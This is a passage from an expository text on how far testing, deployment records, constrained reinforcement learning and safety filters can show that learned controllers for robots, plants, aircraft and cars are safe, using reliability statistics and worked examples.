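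This is much better evidence of endurance than the fusion experiments or the dogfights provide, because it covers 35 days and a full year, including both summer and winter. It is also evidence of a practical benefit, although the comparison is with people turning valves, not with the best conventional controller an engineer could have designed for the column.

The policy ran one section of a chemical plant, although Yokogawa's headline described it as controlling the plant. The company deployed the policy through a standard plant control system, with operators on duty. Chemical plants also normally have separate shutdown equipment that acts regardless of the controller. The process is slow enough for these protections to help. An operator who notices a liquid level rising over ten minutes has time to take over, while someone standing next to a falling robot does not. Neither announcement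 included the number of operator interventions or alarms, so readers cannot tell whether the 35 days of autonomous control included any close calls.

Yokogawa has since moved to larger installations. In 2025 it announced that several of its learned controllers were running together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they help to remove acidic gases. It reported cuts of 10 to 15 per cent in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs those gases) and about 5 per cent in the use of electricity. When several controllers run connected equipment, each one's actions disturb the others, a problem that does not arise with a single column. The reported savings do not measure how strong that effect was.

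Power grids have no comparable success so far. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) lists seven applications in which reinforcement learning "shows promise", from frequency control to restoring supply after a blackout. The operating limits are narrow. A North American grid must typically keep its frequency between 59.8 and 60.2 hertz and its voltage within 5 per cent of the nominal value. Jin expects a learned controller to need either a safety layer that corrects its actions or a simpler, trusted controller that can take over. Much of the existing equipment was built before anyone considered connecting such software to it.

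### What a 96 per cent success rate counts

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) describes it as the company's most capable so far. Like π₀, it is a vision-language-action model. Such models learn mostly from demonstrations, so its results are more relevant to learned control in general than to reinforcement learning.

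The announcement's best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets from bins and packed them into containers for the line. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that one model managed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 per cent in what Gasgoo calls a proof of concept.

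A task success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, so its meaning depends on what counts as one attempt. Two robots that place brackets in containers of ten could both report a 96 per cent success rate. If the first robot's rate is for single brackets, only about 66 per cent of its containers will be completely correct. If the second robot's rate is for whole containers, about 99.6 per cent of its brackets are placed correctly, and it makes roughly a tenth as many mistakes as the first.

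Every failure also counts equally in the rate, whether a bracket slips back into the bin, which wastes a few seconds, or the arm swings into a worker, which may cause serious injury. An attempt still counts as a success if the robot trembles, overheats a motor or knocks against the bin before it places the bracket. The 96 per cent therefore measures neither stability nor the rate of constraint violations.

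Google did not disclose how long the trial of part-sorting robots in Mercedes factories ran, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help, according to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), a Slovenian report. How often people helped matters most, because if a worker may free a stuck bracket and let the robot continue, the success rate measures the robot and the worker together.

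In a factory, even a small failure rate adds up. A robot that handles one bracket every 30 seconds and fails on 4 per cent of them makes about 38 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99 per cent reliability still makes 100 mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

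The Mercedes figure also comes from a single task. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), highlights several laboratory results. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, up from 0 per cent for the previous model, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75 per cent, up from 29, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, up from 0. That is very fast progress, but success varies so much between tasks that 96 per cent on brackets is a poor guide to how well the same robot would sweep.

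### Humanoids that walk, and fall

Reinforcement learning is used on hardware most often in legged robots. Two laboratory examples are the humanoid that kept running outdoors in *Chasing Stability* and the trotting quadruped of Kordos and colleagues. The newest systems combine walking with handling objects. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, as its first model to control an entire humanoid, which can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it into a bin on a low shelf.

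Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reproduces the company's success rates for picking things up with the whole body: 76.3 per cent from a shelf, 68.4 per cent from a table and 45.7 per cent from the floor. Reaching the floor requires a deep bend, which makes it harder to balance and to see and grasp the object. The rates do not separate missed grasps from falls, so they cannot be used to judge the robot's stability.

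Public races give a less flattering picture than laboratory videos because everyone can see the failures. In April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half-marathon in Beijing. Wired's *Stumbling and Overheating, Most Humanoid Robots Fail to Finish Half-Marathon in Beijing* (2025) reports that six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes. Human handlers accompanied the robots along the course. The race shows how much help a robot can need over a distance longer than most demonstrations attempt. It does not give a fall rate for learned policies, because the robots used different kinds of controller, and overheating and empty batteries are not control failures.

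A month later, a video spread of a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a small crane. The robot suddenly flails its arms and legs, drags the crane's stand and knocks equipment over while two men get out of the way. No public investigation has established which controller was running or why the robot moved as it did, though many viewers thought they were seeing an AI out of control. The video is evidence that a humanoid of this size can hurt people. But a faulty sensor, a bad command or a conventional controller could produce similar motion, so the video doesn't show that learning was responsible.

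In July 2025, another H1, owned by the American robot-fighting company REK, thrashed while hanging from a tether. The company's head, Cix Liv, said this happened because the team ran a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. This is the operator's own diagnosis, and no recordings have been published to support it, but it is plausible given how feedback works.

A walking policy learns that pushing with a foot changes how the body leans. When the robot hangs in the air, its feet have nothing to push against. Suppose the policy shifts a leg's target position by 0.2 times the measured lean at every step. On the ground, the lean soon shrinks and the shifts stop. In the air, a steady lean of 0.1 radians moves the target by 0.02 radians a step, or one radian a second at 50 steps a second, until the joint reaches its limit. The moving legs also swing the hanging body, which changes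 the measured lean and causes more movement. If Liv is right, the policy was controlling a plant that its training had never included, and the tether meant to protect the robot helped cause the failure.

Drone racing offers a better example of how to report failures. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between a learned controller called Swift and three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races. The paper also explains the ten defeats: Swift collided with the opponent in four, hit a gate in four, and was slower in two. It therefore lost nearly a third of its races after a collision, which the headline result does not show. That rate is acceptable for a small racing drone but would be unacceptable for a passenger aircraft.

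### How much of the success belongs to the policy

The plasma policies, the fighter agents and the distillation controller each worked as part of a larger system, and the published results describe that system as a whole. If a policy issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 steps, and the protections around it stop 99 out of 100 of those commands, an observer sees one failure in 100,000 steps. On a machine whose protections stop only 90 out of 100, the same policy would cause failures ten times as often. The observer could not predict this without a log of the blocked commands.

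Conventional controllers also depend on interlocks, and nobody requires an ordinary autopilot to be proven without them. It therefore makes sense to judge the complete system, and by that standard the Yokogawa column is a success. But this conclusion applies to that column, with its operators and valves, and does not transfer to another plant just because the same algorithm trained the policy there.

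The operating range is also part of the system. The PACMAN policy controlled heating in a chosen kind of plasma, the X-62A followed a planned build-up of manoeuvres, and the Apollo robots handled metal brackets. Narrowing the range makes a controller safer, often with less effort than improving its training, but it also keeps the policy away from conditions that would expose its faults. The X-15-3's adaptive controller had earned good ratings from its pilots before an electrical disturbance took the aircraft outside the conditions the controller could handle.

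Failures are almost certainly under-reported, though nobody knows by how much. Companies have little reason to publish runs in which their robots broke, and laboratories usually repair a broken robot and try again. Kordos and colleagues are unusual in having reported violations on real obstacle courses. Failures can also be overstated, because a video of a spectacular failure spreads further than one of an uneventful hour of work, and viewers may blame a learned policy that was not running at the time.

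Better records will matter more as more machines are deployed. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report the miles they drove and each time a driver had to take over. Companies differed on which takeovers counted, but the reports included both the number of interventions and the distance driven, so a rate could be calculated. Most of the machines discussed here lack a published figure for interventions, amount of operation, or both. Yokogawa published the hours without the interventions, DARPA reported that the safety pilots never stepped in during the dogfights but not how long the agents flew, and Google published a percentage without either number.

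## How much testing would show that a learned controller is safe?

Even a complete record of hours and failures supports only a limited claim, because a failure rate can be too low to show up in the runs so far and still too high for the machine. A short calculation gives the limit. Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, whatever happens in the other runs. The probability that n runs all succeed is then

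(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes n test runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 such runs, the rate could still be almost 3 per cent. The controller may be much better than that, but one that fails in 3 per cent of runs would complete 100 without a failure about one time in 20.

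In one of the earlier experiments, the bounding robot of Kordos and colleagues succeeded in all five runs on flat ground, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact equation because 3/n is too rough for so few runs.) Gillen and colleagues' PPO walker never fell in 300 runs, which puts its fall rate below 1 per cent. Its single fall after fine-tuning is not evidence that the policy got worse. When a test includes failures, the 3 in 3/n rises to 4.7 for one failure and 7.8 for three.

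For a machine that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of runs. If failures occur at a constant rate, t hours without a failure imply a rate below about 3/t per hour. The distillation column in Japan ran for 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, this shows only that failures occur less often than once in 280 hours, or about 12 days.

### A billion hours

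Civil aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this standard is reasonable. If one of an aircraft's many critical systems just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure from that system in 30 years.

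| Tolerable failure rate | Clean hours needed | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, or about one in 10 billion per hour. At that rate, the average wait for a first failure is 10 billion hours, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one unit or 114 years with 10,000. A single failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot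 establish reliability at this level.

They also examined whether testing could be shortened by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after programmers removed one bug to 0.08 per cent after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the programmers would have to wait hundreds of thousands of years for the last one to appear. Frequent faults appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold over 90 repairs, while total testing time grew almost 12-fold.

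Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about testing by asking how long a system with a clean record is likely to stay clean. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees t clean hours, the probability of another s clean hours is

t / (t + s)

A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000, but only a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. Testers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have a 50 per cent chance of a billion more.

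Other evidence, such as a company's track record, helps less than one might hope. If a company's last ten products all met their target, similar reasoning gives a probability of 11 in 12 that the next one will, which is encouraging but far below the certainty that the target requires. Littlewood and Strigini advise designers of critical systems to arrange the whole system so that it does not depend on such extremely reliable software, but they do not conclude that these systems should avoid computers.

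In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the clean-run formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

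| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

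The figure in the second row is so much larger because estimating a failure rate requires enough failures to count. The relative margin of error on a count of x is about 1.96/√x, so an estimate within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths. The third row allows a 20 per cent chance that the test misses a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of these cars before they were sold, at least with respect to deaths and injuries.

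### What a large fleet can show

Ten years later, Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, has nearly reached the 275 million miles in their example. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. If we treat the human figure as exact, the upper limit of 7.8 for three failures puts the cars' true rate below about 13 per cent of the human rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

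Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared crash reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 35 per cent in San Francisco and 76 per cent in Phoenix, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed slightly more often than people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population.

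This is good evidence that the service is safer than human driving where it operates. It covers the complete service, including remote staff whom the cars can ask for help, rather than a single learned policy. Such evidence was possible because human drivers have serious crashes often enough to provide a measurable benchmark, and Waymo's cars have far fewer. At 25 miles per hour, the human benchmark is about one serious crash in 190,000 hours, roughly 5,000 times the rate that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure.

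Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused 2.96 deaths over the same distance. The formula requires 3, so even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short.

Most of the evidence also came after the cars had begun carrying passengers. Waymo instead bases its decisions to release new software on a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests and analysis. IIHS warns that the current system for collecting crash data would be inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo was the only company in the study that published its mileage.

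### Counting independent trials

A test can contain fewer independent trials than it appears to. A policy that acts 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions in an hour, but these are not 180,000 independent trials, because each state depends on the one before. If neither the simulator nor the policy contains any randomness, 100 runs from the same starting state are identical and provide no more evidence than one. In loops that amplify tiny differences, a slightly different starting state may lead to a different outcome, so one run without a failure is weak evidence that runs from nearby states would also be safe.

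Real runs always differ a little, but they often share a cause of failure. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 runs without a fall, 100 on each of ten floors, and whether it falls depends only on the floor. The runs then amount to only ten independent tests, so the upper bound on the share of floors that make the robot fall is 26 per cent, rather than the 0.3 per cent that 1,000 independent tests would give.

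Independence matters again when engineers add a backup controller to avoid such long tests. If two controllers each fail in one hour out of 10,000, and their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. If 1 per cent of the failures have a common cause, both fail together about once in a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Two policies trained in the same simulator are likely to share its errors. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot confirm independence at the level aviation needs, because the test would take too long.

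### When the test differs from the job

Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. Suppose a walking policy falls in 0.1 per cent of runs on dry floors and 20 per cent on wet ones. If 1 per cent of the test runs are on wet floors, the robot falls in 0.3 per cent of all test runs. In a building where 30 per cent of runs are on wet floors, the same policy falls in 6 per cent of runs, 20 times as often.

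The mix of conditions a feedback controller meets also depends on the machine. A worn motor responds more weakly, so the robot strays further from its target and spends more time in states that the tests on a new robot rarely reached. Supervision distorts the sample too. If a safety pilot takes over whenever an aircraft behaves oddly, the test leaves out the states from which the controller would have had to recover.

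Waymo corrects for part of this problem by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same areas. This matters because the human rate of injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. But none of these areas gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, so the results provide no evidence of how safe the cars are in snow or on freeways.

### When the policy changes

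Strictly speaking, every new version of a policy starts with no record. The X-62A's teams changed thousands of lines of software per flight on average, and a single clean flight rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Engineers can reasonably carry over some confidence from earlier versions, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to trust a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a network carries more of this risk than an ordinary repair, because a training update usually changes most of the network's parameters, while a programmer can change one line and leave the rest alone.

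Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. If 20 releases had each driven an equal share, human drivers would have had 2.9 serious crashes over the distance each release drove. The formula requires 3, so the data from a single release, even one with no serious crashes, would fall just short of showing that it was better than a human driver.

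The problem is especially severe for a controller that keeps learning. If it updates its policy once a second, each version gets only one second of testing. Engineers can instead test the learning procedure as a whole, but then each of the n trials must be a complete period of learning on the machine, from the first update to the last.

### Runs that end too early

The formula bounds the probability of failure only within the length of a run. The slowly growing system that exceeded its limit at step 463 would pass any number of 200-step tests.

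Overheating is a more realistic example. Suppose a robot's motor starts at 20 °C and would eventually settle at 120 °C, with its temperature covering 63 per cent of the remaining difference every 20 minutes. It reaches 59 °C after ten minutes and exceeds its 90 °C limit after 24. A team could complete 3,000 ten-minute tests, letting the motor cool after each, and correctly report a failure rate below one in 1,000 per test. The same robot would overheat in every half-hour shift. The tests total 500 hours, but they are not equivalent to 500 hours of continuous operation, because the risk of overheating grows the longer the motor runs. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that varies over a mission takes even more testing, since the tester has to measure it separately at each point in the mission.

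### Searching for failures

Most runs in random testing cover situations that the controller handles easily. Suppose a robot meets a wet floor once in 10,000 runs and falls on it half the time, so its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. A thousand random runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of including a fall.

An engineer who suspects that wet floors cause falls can start half of the 1,000 runs on a wet floor. About 250 runs then end in a fall, which greatly exaggerates the failure rate, but the engineer can correct for this. Wet floors occur in half of these runs but normally in only one in 10,000, so each fall counts as 1/5,000 of a fall. The 250 falls become 0.05 falls in 1,000 runs, or one in 20,000, which is the correct rate. This method, called importance sampling, gives the rate to within about 10 per cent here. Random testing would need about 10 million runs to do as well.

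The hard part is knowing which situations to test. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) proposed learning this from weaker versions of the same controller, which fail more often. A model learns from their failures which situations are dangerous, then selects test situations for the finished controller. Much of the data already exists from training. On a simulated humanoid and a simulated driving task, this method found failures and estimated their rate in minutes to hours, where random testing took days. It works if the finished controller fails in much the same situations as the weaker ones. A robot that learns to run only late in training, for example, may fail in ways that the slower versions could not.

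Another technique, called splitting, suits failures that build up gradually. The tester starts many simulated runs and measures how close each comes to the limit. Runs that get partway there become the starting points for new runs with fresh random disturbances, and this repeats at each stage. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, and the limit is six stages away, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage estimate this to within about 23 per cent (one standard error). That takes 6,000 short runs, whereas random testing would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy. Splitting gains little if a single wrong command causes the failure, because then no run comes partway to the limit first.

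Simulated search can also produce a crash rate for a complete driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) fills a virtual road network with realistic traffic, including unusual and dangerous behaviour. It tested the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so errors in perception cannot explain the crashes. But the rate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. A crash rate this high can also be measured without rare-event methods, and it is harder to measure the rate of a controller that crashes once in a million miles.

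One failure disproves the claim that a controller never fails, but a search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence for it. Suppose a drone has twelve state variables and its controller fails only in a region that covers a tenth of the range of each. The region fills one trillionth of the state space, so tests from random starting states will almost never reach it. A guided search can do far better if states become gradually more dangerous towards the region, but it may miss the region if they don't. Random sampling missed Tariq and colleagues' unwanted equilibrium, which was a single point.

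A search that finds no failures does not even justify the 3/n bound for ordinary use, because the engineer did not draw the runs from ordinary use. Importance sampling can correct for that only if the engineer knows how common each situation is. If wet floors are ten times as common as the engineer assumed, the estimated failure rate is ten times too low. No search can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce, such as a vibration in an arm that the simulator models as rigid.

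### What certification asks for

Aviation authorities have never required a billion-hour test of software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours officially excludes software faults. A joint American and European draft of the guidance for airborne software, written in 1992, set no numerical targets for software errors because no method could measure them with enough confidence. It called for good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini argue that these provide far less assurance than is needed.

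IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the recommendation is strongest at the standard's highest safety level, even though the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. The standard's lowest level for continuous control allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and even that takes 300,000 failure-free hours to support.

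In draft guidance from 1991, British nuclear regulators instead told designers to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a test rig can realistically run for a shutdown system. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. This is easier to arrange for a reactor, which can shut down, than for an aircraft in flight.

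None of these rules was written for learned controllers. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. They apply to AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning later, so the proposal does not yet cover a flight controller trained that way, whether or not it keeps learning in flight.

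A 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in service, and treats their safety as separate problems. An authority can test and approve a network that has stopped learning. For a controller that keeps learning, it would have to approve the learning procedure and the limits on what that procedure may change, because the policy it tested might have changed a second later.

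## Do constrained training and safety filters prevent violations?

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so engineers also try to build a machine's limits into its controller. They can do this in training, by making violations count against the policy, or in operation, with a safety filter that changes dangerous actions before they reach the plant. Constrained training usually makes violations rarer without eliminating them. A filter can eliminate them if its model of the plant is right and the actuators are strong enough, but the machine may then get stuck before reaching its target.

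### Letting training set the penalty

Designers rarely know in advance how large a fixed penalty must be to make a policy respect a limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too large a penalty may keep the policy from learning anything. The paper, which accompanied OpenAI's set of simulated tasks, *Safety Gym* (2019), proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard alternative.

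In that approach the policy receives a cost c at every step as well as a reward r. The cost is typically 1 when the plant breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. The problem, called a constrained Markov decision process, is to

maximise the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

while keeping the average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below d

where d is a budget that the designer chooses. Many algorithms combine the two with a multiplier λ. They train the policy to maximise

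return − λ × (cost − d)

and adjust the multiplier as they go:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η sets the size of each adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the policy exceeds its budget and can fall once it is within it.

The reactor described earlier has a yield that peaks at 135 °C but a temperature limit of 120 °C. Let the cost be the temperature minus 120, with a budget of zero. With a penalty of λ points per degree, the best temperature is 135 − 5λ. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the policy finds the best temperature after every adjustment, the temperature goes from 135 to 127.5, then 123.75, and approaches 120 as λ approaches 3. The designer no longer has to calculate the right penalty, but the reactor stays above its limit throughout the adjustment, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

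The multiplier λ and the policy form a feedback loop that can oscillate. With η at 0.24, if the policy responds to each new value of λ at once, the error in λ shrinks to a fifth with each adjustment. If the policy responds one adjustment late, the error behaves like the delayed plant discussed earlier, and the swings grow by 9.5 per cent with each adjustment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this oscillation in practice, with training alternating between policies that violate the constraint and policies that are too cautious.

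Some methods use ideas from control engineering to make training steadier. They adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ in response to the current cost and its trend, as well as the accumulated excess cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances acting on the cost. However, these methods still only limit the average cost.

### What a limit on the average allows

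In their benchmark *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe if its average cost per run stays below 25. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and each step in violation costs 1. A policy that breaks the limit for 20 steps in every run has an average cost of 20. So does a policy that breaks it for all 1,000 steps in one run out of 50 and never in the others, so both count as safe. If the limit is on how hard a robot may press against a person, and the policy acts 50 times a second, the second policy makes the robot press too hard for 20 seconds in one run out of 50.

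Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to average costs because they do not distinguish rare severe violations from frequent mild ones. Discounting the cost makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.99, a policy that breaks its limit at every step from step 500 onwards has a discounted cost of about 0.66, which is lower than that of a policy that breaks it only once, at the first step.

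Policies also tend to use up the budget, since breaking the limit often earns reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), policies trained with PPO and a multiplier had average costs between 18.5 and 20.8 on six simulated tasks with a budget of 20.

Researchers have proposed stricter constraints. A chance constraint limits the share of runs that go wrong, and a tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst runs. A constraint can also apply to every state the plant visits. The two policies above fare very differently under these:

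| Constraint | 25 violating steps in every run | 1,000 violating steps in 25 runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Met (25) | Met (25) |
| At most 5% of runs contain a violation | Broken (100%) | Met (2.5%) |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs at most 25 | Met (25) | Broken (500) |
| No violation at any step | Broken | Broken |

A chance constraint also depends on the length of a run. If 1 per cent of 20-second runs contain a violation and the runs are independent, an hour of operation has an 84 per cent chance of containing at least one violation.

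Limits on machines usually apply at every moment. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such constraints some of the most common in real applications and some of the hardest for reinforcement learning. In principle, setting the allowed average number of violations per step to zero would enforce a limit at every moment, because even one violation would raise the average above zero. But then the multiplier that sets the penalty for violations can never fall during training, even when the policy has become too cautious.

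### Violations in recent tests

In 2019, Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates the penalty at every update, did worse on Safety Gym than methods that adjust a multiplier gradually. Seven years later, no method is clearly best. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods on eight simulated tasks, and none did best on all of them. Learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved.

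Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, counted the runs without a violation instead of reporting average costs. In both of their simulated tasks, following the target path exactly would break a limit. A vehicle follows a line that weaves 2.5 metres to either side of its lane's centre, but must stay within 1.8 metres of that centre. A drone flies a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but must stay below a ceiling of 3 metres. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 runs.

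| Method | Vehicle: clean runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: clean runs | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL (a filter with a learned backup policy) | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

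The multiplier method and CPO are trained to limit an average, so this test is stricter than their training objective. Even so, a method that lets the vehicle leave its permitted range in 70 per cent of runs would not protect a real vehicle.

There were no violations in 10,000 vehicle runs with the large penalty. But those runs came from only ten trained policies, and ten successes are consistent with a failure probability of up to 26 per cent for the next policy trained. The safety filters also had no violations, and a mathematical argument supports their test results.

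### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h is positive inside the set that the filter protects, zero on its boundary and negative outside. To keep the plant inside, h must not fall when it is zero. A rule that acted only at the boundary would have to change the action abruptly at the last moment, so the barrier condition slows the approach in advance:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The number α, which the designer chooses, sets how fast the plant may approach the boundary. If the condition always holds, h can't fall faster than an exponential curve:

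h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

The right-hand side never reaches zero, so a plant that starts inside the set stays inside. This makes the set forward invariant.

For many machines, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the action u:

dx/dt = F(x) + B(x)u

By the chain rule, dh/dt is then ∇h · (F + Bu), where ∇h is the gradient of h. The barrier condition becomes a linear inequality in the action, a · u ≥ b, with

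a = Bᵀ∇h and b = −αh − ∇h · F

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the policy's. If the policy's action satisfies the inequality, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies

u = u_policy + (b − a · u_policy) × a / |a|²

which is the smallest change that satisfies it. This formula takes hardly any time to compute. With several constraints, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem instead.

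In the simplest case the action is the plant's speed, dx/dt = u, and the limit is x ≤ 1. With h = 1 − x and α = 2, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(1 − x)

At x = 0 a policy may move towards the limit at a speed of up to 2, and at x = 0.9 at a speed of up to 0.2. If the policy always commands full speed towards the limit, the plant gets ever closer to 1 but never passes it. This guarantee holds for any policy, however bad, provided that the model is exact, an action that satisfies the condition exists at every state in the set, and the correction is continuous.

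### Where filters fail

Suppose an unmodelled push of 0.3 acts on this plant, so that dx/dt is really u + 0.3. A policy that keeps driving forward now comes to rest where 2(1 − x) + 0.3 = 0, at x = 1.15. The plant stays outside its limit even though the filter works as designed. A sensor that reads 0.1 too low would, alone, move the resting point to 1.1.

If the engineer knows that the push never exceeds 0.3, the filter can require u ≤ 2(1 − x) − 0.3, and the plant stops at 1. Raising α from 2 to 20 without this correction reduces the overshoot to 0.015. Some modelling errors don't cause a violation. For example, if the actuator is twice as strong as expected, dx/dt is at most 4(1 − x), which still falls to zero at the limit.

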